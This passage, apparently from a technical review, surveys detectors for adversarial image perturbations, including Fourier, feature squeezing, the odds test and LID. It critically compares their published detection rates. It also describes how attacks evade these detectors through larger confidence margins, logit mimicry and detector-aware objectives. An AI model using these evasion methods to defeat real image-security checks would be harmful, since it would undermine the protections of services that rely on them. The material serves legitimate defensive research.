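Matching the training attack to the test attack doesn't always solve the problem. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) trained a separate copy of its Fourier detector, described earlier, for each attack. The simpler version of the detector uses only the frequency magnitudes of the image itself. An attack changes different pixels in different images, so the changes look random. Frequency magnitudes don't depend on position, so they show regularities in the perturbation more clearly.

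Each copy of the detector was trained on about 6,400 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial counterparts. Against the fixed-budget attacks at ε = 0.03, just under 8/255, accuracy was 98.1% for FGSM, 93.5% for BIM and 93.6% for PGD. It was only 59.0% against DeepFool and 54.7% against Carlini-Wagner, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Harder and colleagues attribute these low scores to the fact that both attacks minimise the perturbation.

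Lorenz and colleagues took the detector further and varied AutoAttack's budget. The table below shows their CIFAR-10 results for the image-only version, with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) making the decision. They reported miss rates and F1 scores but no false positive rates. The F1 score combines the number of attacks caught (TP), attacks missed (FN) and clean images flagged (FP):

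F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

The published figures are consistent with a test set of 300 adversarial and 300 clean images. The false positive rates in the fourth column come from the formula and assume a test set of this makeup.

| Attack | Fools the classifier | Detector misses | Clean images flagged | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
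| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 28% | 9.8% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 38% | 14.9% |
| AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 41.3% | 53% | 9.6% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 56% | 42.7% |

The detector barely distinguishes DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones. It flags 47% of DeepFool images but also 42% of clean images, and for Carlini-Wagner the figures are 57% and 56%. If someone set the threshold to flag only 5% of clean images, a detector this close to chance would miss around 95% of the attacks. The version that takes the classifier's feature maps (the grids of numbers its layers compute) as input did no better. It missed 47% of DeepFool and 41% of Carlini-Wagner images, with false positive rates of 50% or more.

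A mismatch between training and testing can't explain these failures. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, an earlier workshop paper by Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), took 1,500 examples from each attack, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. It doesn't say whether each budget got its own detector, but the false positive rates suggest that each one did. The false positive rate doubles when the budget falls from 8/255 to 4/255, although the attack fools the classifier on every image at both budgets. A single detector would have flagged clean images at about the same rate both times. So these detectors were trained on perturbations of the same kind and size as the ones they were tested on, and still did worse as the perturbations shrank.

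The best of these budgets for an attacker on CIFAR-10 is 1/255. A larger one gets caught more often, and a smaller one too often fails to fool the classifier. This trade-off mostly disappears on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. AutoAttack at 1/255 still fooled the classifier on 99.95% of these images, and the image-only detector missed 54.7% of the resulting adversarial images, compared with 48.3% for DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues claim that other attacks beat AutoAttack even at its best budget when a simple detector is used. Their claim holds on CIFAR-10, but not for this detector on the larger ImageNet images.

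On the same images, the version that reads feature maps missed only 5.7% of AutoAttack examples at 1/255 and 24.7% at 0.5/255, but 52.7% of DeepFool examples. The likely reason is that AutoAttack, like PGD, keeps altering the image after the label has changed, whereas DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. Continuing past the boundary can change the network's internal features a lot even when the pixels barely change. A detector that reads those features may therefore catch such an attack even when the perturbation is too small for an image-only detector.

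AutoAttack's components, which include the minimum-size attack FAB, show the same contrast. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the components separately at 8/255 for the workshop paper, the image-only detector had an F1 score of 94 against one of the PGD variants and 60 against FAB. The feature-map version scored 96 and 55. (Flagging half of all images at random gives 50.) In AutoAttack's standard mode, FAB receives only the images that both PGD variants failed on. With an undefended classifier there are almost none, so the near-perfect detection of "AutoAttack" is mostly detection of PGD.

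### Why did Metzen's detector do better on DeepFool?

On ImageNet, the detectors of Metzen and colleagues reached 85% and 91% accuracy against the two versions of DeepFool they had trained on. DeepFool images evidently contain detectable traces of the attack, which the Fourier detector of Lorenz and colleagues missed.

Scarce training data is one plausible reason. Metzen and colleagues used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial copies, while Lorenz and colleagues had 1,200 examples per attack. In the feature-map version, a single layer could supply more than 300,000 frequency values for each image, so the detector had far more features than examples. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Harder and colleagues had several times as many examples as Lorenz and colleagues, and their image-only detector did little better.

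The features each detector uses probably matter more. Frequency magnitudes discard phase, which records where each pattern is in the image. Metzen's branch is a convolutional network, so it can respond to combinations of features at particular places. Harder and colleagues also built a detector from the phase of the feature maps and report that it performs very well on all five attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. This supports the idea that minimum-size attacks change the arrangement of the features more than their overall strength at each frequency.

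The comparison is rough, since the classifiers differed and Metzen and colleagues used the algorithm from the first version of the DeepFool paper. Still, it limits what we can conclude when a detector does no better than chance on DeepFool. That result applies to a detector that uses frequency magnitudes and a certain amount of training data, and another detector may do much better.

### Is AutoAttack unrealistically strong?

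Lorenz and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from their results. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255, the default setting of RobustBench, is "unrealistically strong": it alters images so much that even a simple detector catches nearly all of them, while other attacks fool the classifier about as often and are far harder to detect. They worry that a benchmark like this could hold back defences that would be useful in practice. (A few months earlier, the workshop paper had presented a 100% detection rate on the same benchmark as a promising result for the detector.)

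Trials with human observers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* suggest that people may notice perturbations of 8/255 too easily for the attacks to count as truly successful.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which was not designed to evade detection, to measure how often a classifier is right when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. For that purpose, an attack should use as much of this budget as helps, and being inconspicuous has no value. Any error AutoAttack finds is a classifier error within the budget, whether or not a detector would have flagged the image. A less conspicuous attack might find the same error with a smaller change.

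Whether a budget of 8/255 is excessive also depends on the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues attacked networks that had not been trained to resist attacks. Against their CIFAR-10 network, a budget of 2/255 already succeeded 94% of the time, so 8/255 was about four times what most images required. That budget is much harder to call excessive for the hardened classifiers that RobustBench ranks. In June 2021, the leader on CIFAR-10 still classified 66.56% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, so even the full budget failed on most images.

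A detector's score against AutoAttack at the benchmark's budget of 8/255 is a poor guide to its score against smaller perturbations. An attacker doesn't have to use that budget and can run AutoAttack itself at 1/255.

Larger images make perturbations at the default budget even easier to detect. Against the image-only detector with a random forest, AutoAttack's undetected success rate at 8/255 on ImageNet fell from 11.0% at 32 × 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 × 64 and 0.7% at 128 × 128. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner did not weaken as the images grew. Much of this difference may come from how L2 size scales with the image. Changing each of n values by a fixed ε gives an L2 size of ε·√n, so going from 32 to 128 pixels a side quadruples it. The perturbation from an attack that minimises L2 size doesn't have to grow in this way.

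### Detectors that never train on an attack

If a detector trained only on clean images misses small perturbations, the cause must be something other than training on large ones.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes such a detector for street scenes. The network takes a photograph and produces a map that labels every pixel, with labels such as road or car, and a map of distances. In a clean photograph, the outline of a car tends to appear in the same place in the image and both maps. An attack disrupts the maps, so the outlines no longer match. The detector extracts the edges from the image and both maps, compares them in pairs, and flags an attack when at least two of the three similarity scores fall below thresholds set on clean images.

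Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make these edges agree more closely, so that a disturbance would stand out. Their ε is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. On KITTI, one of their two collections of street scenes, this training raised the detection rate for FGSM from 70% to 97% at ε = 8, but only from 35% to 42% at ε = 4. The next table shows the percentage of attacked images that the full detector flagged, with a false positive rate of 5%.

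| Data and attack | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FGSM | 6 | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| Cityscapes, FGSM | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At ε = 1, the detector flags attacked KITTI images about as often as clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD attacks at ε = 4 or less can still fool the network to a large degree without being detected.

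On Cityscapes, the detector reliably caught all the adversarial attacks from ε = 8, but on KITTI it missed 29% of PGD images and 26% of BIM images at that strength. The paper nevertheless states that the detector reliably catches all perturbations from ε = 8. It makes the useful point that if the detector handles everything above some strength, the network itself only has to resist weaker attacks. The paper puts this threshold between 4 and 8, but its KITTI results would put it closer to 16, so the network would have to resist stronger attacks than the paper suggests.

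The detector also flagged 96% of KITTI images with ordinary Gaussian noise at ε = 8. It responds to damaged outputs, whatever the cause. The adversarial images it misses at low ε are those whose edges still roughly agree.

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes a detector that uses neither adversarial examples nor the classifier. It computes one number from the image:

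T = gradient energy / pixel energy

The gradient energy is a weighted sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and the pixel energy is the sum of squared pixel values. "Mimetic" refers to the numerical method used to calculate the differences, which is as accurate at the borders of the image as in the interior. In a natural photograph, large differences occur mostly along the edges of objects. A perturbation made from the signs of gradients switches between positive and negative from pixel to pixel throughout the image, which raises T.

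Corbino tested this on one photograph of peppers at ε = 16/255 in L-infinity. FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the accuracy of the numerical method. PGD raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times, even though it made the classifier almost certain of its wrong answer, "maraca". FGSM raised T more because it changes every pixel by the full ε, while PGD changes some pixels by less. A smooth wave with the same maximum amplitude left T within 1% of its clean value. Corbino expects an attacker who deliberately keeps T low to evade detection even better.

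Corbino reports no other budgets, but a rough calculation indicates how fast the signal would fade as ε shrinks. If the perturbation keeps its shape and is unrelated to the edges in the photograph, the extra gradient energy is proportional to ε², so halving ε cuts the excess to a quarter. For the most sensitive version, T at 8/255 would be about 2.0 times its clean value for FGSM and 1.3 times for PGD. At 4/255, the ratios would be about 1.25 and 1.08. Whether a rise of 8% is detectable depends on how much T varies between clean photographs, say between a picture of sky and a picture of gravel. The experiment used only one clean image, so it gives no false positive rate at any threshold.

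Harder and colleagues also found FGSM easier to detect than PGD at the same ε, and in the KITTI results it was much easier to detect at ε = 8. A detection rate for "ε = 8/255" therefore means little without the name of the attack, and a rate for FGSM alone is likely to overstate how well the detector works.

### Budget sweeps from 2025 and 2026

EPS-AD, a newer detector, has the same weakness. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested it on attacks the detector had not seen and found an average AUROC of 0.94 at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, and a notably lower one at 4/255. The paper is about making attacks that work on networks other than the one they were built for, and it uses 4/255 as its main budget partly because detectors already handle the larger ones so well.

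The combined score of Yun and colleagues' two-part detector also generally improved as the perturbation budget rose, so the detector was weakest at the smallest budgets.

Many evaluations still can't reveal this weakness. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, trains its detectors on PGD examples at 8/255. It tests them against four attacks that take the detector into account, all with the same 8/255 budget. The attacks are demanding in other respects, but the results don't show how well the detectors work at 2/255.

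A sweep of attack strengths should also track false alarms, because a detector can catch every attack while flagging more and more clean inputs. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, both detectors caught 100% of attacks on MNIST at every L2 budget tested. Their false positive rates stayed below 3% up to ε = 0.2, then rose to about 17% at ε = 1.0 and 80% at ε = 3.0.

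## How can a larger, more confident perturbation avoid detection?

The Fourier detectors were worst at detecting minimum-size attacks. Stability-based detectors have the opposite weakness, so an attacker can try to evade them by using a larger perturbation to make the model more confident in its wrong answer. Feature squeezing shows this most clearly.

### How feature squeezing works

For CIFAR-10, the detector that Xu and colleagues built makes three altered copies of every image:

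- The 5-bit copy has fewer colours. The detector multiplies each colour value (from 0 to 1) by 31, rounds to a whole number and divides by 31 again, which leaves 32 possible values instead of 256.
- The median-filtered copy has each pixel replaced by the median of a 2 × 2 window. This removes isolated bright or dark pixels but keeps edges sharp.
- The third copy comes from non-local smoothing. For each 3 × 3 patch, the detector finds similar patches within a 13 × 13 area and averages them.

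The score is the largest L1 distance between the class probabilities for the original image and those for any of its copies. The threshold is 1.1402, chosen to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. The rate was 4.9% on clean images that were not used to set the threshold.

The L1 distance is twice the probability that has moved between classes, so a score of 1.14 means 57% of the probability has moved. If the classifier gives an adversarial image a 99.9% probability of being in the wrong class, the detector flags it only when at least one squeezer lowers that probability to about 43% or less.

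On MNIST, the detector uses 1-bit colour and the median filter. Squeezing barely changes the classifier's predictions on clean digits, so the threshold is only 0.0029, and a shift of 0.15% of the probability triggers detection.

The original tests included the targeted L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 10. The target was either the next class in the numbering or the class with the lowest predicted probability. The detector caught all successful examples of this attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 20.8% of FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples, which had small L-infinity budgets of 0.016 (about 4/255) and 0.008 (about 2/255), respectively. Each of these rates comes from roughly 50 images or fewer.

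Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escaped detection more often because their perturbations were larger. A short companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), says that squeezing works so well against the Carlini-Wagner attack partly because the attack aims to change the image as little as possible.

Perturbation size can't fully explain the detection rates. The BIM perturbations averaged 0.368 in L2 and the least-likely-class Carlini-Wagner perturbations averaged 0.358, yet the detector caught 55% of the BIM examples and 100% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. It also caught at least 98% of examples from another version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes a few pixels heavily and produced L2 sizes above 2. A median filter is well suited to removing such changes.

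### Raising the confidence

Sharma and Chen used the same trained classifiers and thresholds, drew 100 test images from each dataset, and ran oblivious attacks at higher values of κ. The table gives the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks that evaded the CIFAR-10 detector. The sizes are for the untargeted attack, and the third column gives the change per colour value if the same L2 size were spread evenly over the image.

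| κ | Mean L2 size | Spread evenly | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.3/255 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.71 | 3.3/255 | 78% | 51% | 6% |
| 50 | 1.42 | 6.5/255 | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| 70 | 2.83 | 13/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At κ = 10, no targeted attack evaded the detector, which agrees with the 100% detection rate in the original tests. The untargeted attack evaded it 32% of the time at the same κ, even though its perturbations were smaller on average (0.27, compared with 0.37 and 0.45 for the targeted attacks). So the original result on CIFAR-10 depended on both the low κ and testing only targeted attacks.

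A rough calculation suggests why confidence helps, and why a distant target class needs more of it. Suppose the right class leads the wrong one by m logits on the clean image. An attack with confidence κ must shift this lead by m + κ. If squeezing removes a share ρ of that shift, the wrong class's lead on the squeezed image is

(1 − ρ)(m + κ) − m

With the invented values m = 10 and ρ = 0.75, the wrong class trails by 5 logits after squeezing at κ = 10, is level with the correct class at κ = 30, and still leads by 5 at κ = 50. With the CIFAR-10 threshold, the attack begins to evade detection at about the point where the two classes are level. If the target class starts 20 logits behind instead of 10, the classes are level at κ = 60 instead of 30. An untargeted attack can target whichever wrong class is closest.

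The MNIST threshold is far stricter. By the same two-class reasoning, the wrong class must still lead by about 6.5 logits after squeezing, because with a smaller lead, more than 0.15% of the probability would have moved.

Sharma and Chen also ran BIM, which they call I-FGSM, with increasing L-infinity budgets. To evade the detector every time, the untargeted version needed a budget of 0.07, or about 18/255, on CIFAR-10 and 0.9, close to the difference between black and white, on MNIST. The targeted versions on MNIST succeeded at most 78% of the time when the target was the next class and 67% when it was the least likely class, whatever the budget.

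### Why does the L1 attack need less confidence?

EAD, an attack that adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) objective, reached high evasion rates on MNIST at a much lower κ. All results in this table are for untargeted attacks.

| Data and κ | CW evades | EAD evades | CW mean L1 | EAD mean L1 | CW mean L-infinity | EAD mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0% | 24% | 21.1 | 11.4 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
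| MNIST, 20 | 15% | 80% | 27.2 | 15.3 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, 30 | 64% | 95% | 34.3 | 20.2 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, 40 | 87% | 97% | 42.0 | 26.5 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 32% | 46% | 10.5 | 6.4 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 78% | 78% | 28.8 | 18.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 96% | 94% | 59.3 | 42.4 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | 100% | 100% | 120.2 | 83.1 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The 1-bit squeezer probably accounts for much of the difference on MNIST. It turns every value below 0.5 into black and every value above it into white, so it erases a change from 0.1 to 0.4 but not one from 0.1 to 0.9. EAD makes fewer but larger changes, so more of its perturbation crosses the cutoff. Xu and colleagues had already found that reducing the colour depth does little against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. The MNIST detector also has a median filter, which removes isolated pixels,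 and that may be why EAD still failed about three times in four at κ = 10.

On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone caught 83.6% of all the adversarial examples in the original tests, against 84.5% for the three squeezers together. Median filters are best at removing sparse changes, so it makes sense that EAD gained less there. EAD tied with the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 at κ = 30 and 70 and was slightly behind at κ = 50, although Sharma and Chen write that EAD outperformed it in all cases. With 100 images per test, a gap of two percentage points is two images. Even the 32% at κ = 10 has a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 42%.

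### How visible are the larger perturbations?

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a picture of something else, so evading a detector at high κ is interesting only if the image still looks like the original. Sharma and Chen claim that their examples have "minimal visual distortion". Their evidence is a few rows of randomly selected images, which they didn't ask observers to rate. They acknowledge that distortion is more apparent in targeted attacks, and that the iterative attack clearly distorts MNIST images at the perturbation budgets that worked best.

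The experiment with human observers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* gives a better idea of what people notice. Each of 330 people recruited online saw 50 images of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and altered at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of clean, faintly altered and strongly altered images, then said whether each of the 50 images had been perturbed.

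Participants almost always missed the faintest perturbations, so a habit of answering "perturbed" doesn't explain the detection rates given earlier (a majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255).

These figures don't apply directly to the CIFAR-10 attacks. The photographs in the study were much larger and sharper than a 32 × 32 image, where noise may be harder to tell from ordinary blur. The participants also knew they were looking for perturbations and saw several versions of the same photograph, so they probably noticed more than a person glancing at an unfamiliar image would.

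The evenly spread sizes in the CIFAR-10 table can still be roughly compared with the budgets in the study. At κ = 30, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack evaded the detector 78% of the time with a change equivalent to 3.3/255, a little below the level that most observers noticed. The equivalent is 6.5/255 at κ = 50. At κ = 70 it is 13/255, well above the largest perturbation in the study, and the iterative attack's budget of about 18/255 is more than twice that maximum. "Minimal visual distortion" is therefore plausible at κ = 30 but doubtful at κ = 70, where the evasion rate reached 100%.

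Other work also found that confidence can be raised with little distortion up to a point, after which the distortion grows quickly. *DNNShield* (2022) measures confidence by how many standard deviations the highest logit lies above the mean. It shows two adversarial versions of one image, a barely visible one at 4.18 and one at 12 whose distortion is larger but still imperceptible. Pushing the confidence beyond 12 increased the distortion sharply. *Attack as Defense* (2021) proposes a detector based on adversarial examples being less robust than clean images. Raising κ made them more robust, so high-confidence examples could bypass the detector, but it also added large distortions. The paper suggests pairing its detector with one that detects large distortions.

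An attacker needs to keep a perturbation hard to see only if a person will look at the image. An online service may process millions of images without showing any of them to a person, in which case only another automatic check limits the perturbation's size in practice.

On MNIST, the permitted size also depends on the norm. Xu and colleagues mention that many papers treat an L-infinity change of 0.3 as a reasonable limit. Every setting in the EAD table exceeds that limit on average. So do the Carlini-Wagner examples in the original tests of feature squeezing, which averaged 0.66 or more because that attack minimises L2 size rather than L-infinity size.

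### When the logits are too extreme

A very confident attack can also be detectable from the classifier's logits, though not from its probabilities. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) shows a photograph of an arctic fox and three altered copies. A standard ImageNet network labels all three copies "radio", and although their logits are vastly different, the softmax gives each a confidence of 1.

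Their detector sets an upper limit on the logit for each class. It takes the correctly classified training images of that class, finds the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of their highest logits, and computes

T = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

An image is suspicious if the logit of its predicted class exceeds a threshold T. For example, if the quartiles are 10 and 14 and k = 3, the threshold is 26. At k = 3, the rule wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images in any of the five combinations of dataset and network. Raising k to 4.9 removed every false alarm in the training and test sets. The check adds almost no computation because the classifier already computes the logits.

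How many attacks it catches is less clear. Ozbulak and colleagues give figures of 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% for ImageNet, which measure how much of the range of possible logits lies above the detection threshold, T. For each class, the researchers generated 500 adversarial examples to find the highest logit an attack could reach, L, and calculated (L − T)/L. They describe the results as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but the actual proportion depends on where attacks stop within that range. With T = 26 and L = 100, the formula gives 74% even if nearly every attack stops at a logit of 20 and escapes. The figures don't include a detection rate at any particular κ.

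The attacker can also add a cap to the attack that keeps the winning logit below the limit, as Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge. They propose the limit as a first check that takes little computation, to be used before a more complex detector. Even without a cap, the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't push the wrong class's lead much beyond κ. A lead of 50 logits doesn't require an extreme winning logit either, because part of the lead can come from lowering the other classes' logits. The limit still narrows the options of an attacker who also faces feature squeezing, because the wrong prediction must be confident enough to survive squeezing without its logit exceeding those of genuine images.

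### The odds test

Feature squeezing compares probabilities, so it can miss large changes in the logits. If noise or smoothing cuts the wrong class's lead from 50 logits to 30, its probability stays at almost exactly 100% and the detection score stays near zero. *The Odds are Odd* avoids this problem by testing how the logits change under noise.

Let a be the class that the classifier predicts and b any other class. The detector adds random noise η to the image many times and calculates how much b gains on a, on average:

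g = average of [ Z_b(x + η) − Z_a(x + η) ] − [ Z_b(x) − Z_a(x) ]

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector compares this gain with the gains on clean images of class a. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It flags the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class b.

Suppose the classifier labels an image "dog" with a logit of 12 and gives "cat" a logit of 5. Adding noise to the image shrinks the gap from 7 to 3 on average, a gain of 4 for "cat". If the mean gain on clean dog photographs is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the standardised gain is 3.5, which is suspicious. The large gain for "cat" also suggests that the image was originally a cat, and *The Odds are Odd* uses this to correct the label as well as to detect the attack.

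On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 93.8% to 99.1% of PGD examples on three networks, with false positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% of PGD examples, with a false positive rate of at most 1.9%. It caught 91.6% of L2 Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

Unlike feature squeezing, the odds test caught more attacks as they got stronger. The experiment varied the strength by changing ε and by setting a random share of the perturbation's entries to zero. In both cases, stronger attacks also fooled the classifier more often.

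Adversarial examples stood out in the test because noise tended to move their logits back towards the original class. The test also doesn't depend on adversarial examples lying close to the decision boundary. Their average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37, compared with 0.27 for clean images.

*The Odds are Odd* compares its 99% detection rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 with 55% for feature squeezing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers differed and feature squeezing was tested with a perturbation budget of about 2/255, a quarter of the budget used for the odds test. The larger budget made the attack easier for the odds test to detect.

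### Matching the logits of clean images

*Are Odds Really Odd?* attacked the test on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. Every attack was targeted and had an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

The baseline attack was PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss at κ = 50. A second version averaged the loss over the image and noisy copies of it, so that the image would still be misclassified after noise was added. *The Odds are Odd* had already tested its detector against an attack of this kind, and the detector still caught 71% to 81% of the examples, with false positive rates between 2.8% and 4.5%.

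The mimicry attack tries to make the logits look ordinary. The attacker first collects clean images that the classifier assigns to the target class and averages their logits, once without noise (h) and once with it (h′). The attack then looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′‖₂

An image classified with more confidence than a typical member of the target class is as much of a mismatch as one classified with less, so raising the confidence past the typical level doesn't help the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's thresholds, but does need to know that the detector compares logits with and without noise.

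The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the odds test and a small neural network caught. The network was trained on the Carlini-Wagner examples and takes the same clean and noisy logits as the odds test. Both detectors used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Odds test, 1% FPR | Odds test, 5% FPR | Trained network, 1% FPR | Trained network, 5% FPR |
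|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss, κ = 50 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noise | 3.6% | 48.8% | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Mimicry | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

High confidence alone barely helped attacks evade the odds test. Matching the logits of clean images defeated it within the same perturbation budget, so the gain came from changing the attack's objective, not from a larger perturbation. The detectors flagged these mimicry examples even less often than clean images. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the odds test flagged only 2.2% of the mimicry examples. Aiming for the average logits of a class produces images more typical of that class than many real ones.

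The odds test caught almost no mimicry examples at any noise level, but the strength of the noise mattered for the other attacks. With a tenth of the noise, the test caught only 38.2% of the κ = 50 examples at a 1% false positive rate. With ten times as much, it caught 58.4% of the examples averaged over noise.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, also broke the odds test, along with twelve other published defences, and explained why logit matching works so well. Standard attacks tend to produce examples that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and a detector can use either as a clue. Matching the logits of clean images avoids both. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a variant that matches the features of a single real image from another class at one of the network's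 inner layers, and report that it gets past many detectors. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats a more general criticism of the odds test, that a test built for certain adversarial examples won't necessarily work for all of them.

Training the detector on mimicry examples helped at first. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, a retrained network caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. When the attacker added that network's output to the attack's objective, the network caught only 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it on the resulting examples, the detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those made to evade that final detector. *Are Odds Really Odd?* concludes that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Its experiments support a narrower claim, since they cover one classifier, one dataset and detectors with two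 small hidden layers.

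## Can one detector be trained or assembled to cover many strengths?

Some detectors miss weak attacks and others miss strong ones, so a designer can train a single detector on attacks of many strengths or run several detectors together. The best-documented example of training on many strengths is a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which several groups tested at different confidence levels in 2018 and 2019.

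### How LID works

Scatter dots evenly over a flat sheet and draw a circle around one of them. Doubling the circle's radius quadruples the number of dots inside. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. So the dimension can be worked out from how the count N grows with the radius r:

m = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID applies this idea to the surroundings of a single point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest clean images, where r_k is the largest:

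LID(x) = −1 / [ average over i of ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]

With k = 4 and distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. Doubling all four distances would not change the estimate, because it depends only on their ratios. The estimate is low when the distances vary a lot and high when they are similar.

Clean images are thought to lie on or near thin surfaces within the space of all possible images, and an attack pushes an image off its surface. Suppose it moves the image in the example by a distance h at right angles to the surface. Each distance r becomes √(r² + h²), so the distances grow more alike:

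| Distance h off the surface | Distances to the four neighbours | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.56, 0.71, 0.90, 1.12 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.03, 1.12, 1.25, 1.41 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 2.02, 2.06, 2.14, 2.24 | 17.3 |

Ma and colleagues add that the neighbours of an adversarial image probably come from more than one surface, which should also raise the estimate.

The detector computes an image's LID at every layer of the classifier from distances between the layer's outputs. On CIFAR-10, it takes 100 random clean training images and finds the 20 nearest to the test image at each layer, which gives 26 LID values, one per layer. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these values into a probability that the image is adversarial.

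The training data also include clean images with random noise added, usually Gaussian noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. These noisy images are labeled harmless, so the detector can't succeed by flagging every disturbance of that size.

### The first results

Ma and colleagues tested five attacks: BIM-a (BIM stopped as soon as the classifier errs), BIM-b (BIM always run for 50 steps), FGM (a one-step attack like FGSM), JSMA (which changes a few influential pixels) and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The last column shows results for Bayesian uncertainty, an older score that measures how much the output varies when the network is run many times with random units switched off.

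| Attack | LID, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGM | Uncertainty, trained on FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| BIM-a | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BIM-b | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JSMA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The LID detector trained on FGM carried over well to the other four attacks. The uncertainty detector failed on BIM-b with an AUROC of 0.03, far below chance, meaning it nearly always rated the adversarial images as less suspicious than the clean ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to BIM-b going well past the decision boundary, where switching off units no longer disturbs the wrong answer. When they trained the uncertainty detector on BIM-b itself, its AUROC rose to 0.97 because it could learn to treat *low* uncertainty as suspicious. But it would presumably then have missed the weaker attacks.

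They also tried a detector-aware attack, which lowered the LID score while fooling the classifier. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the detector used only one. They left varying the attack's confidence to future work.

### High confidence defeats the detector

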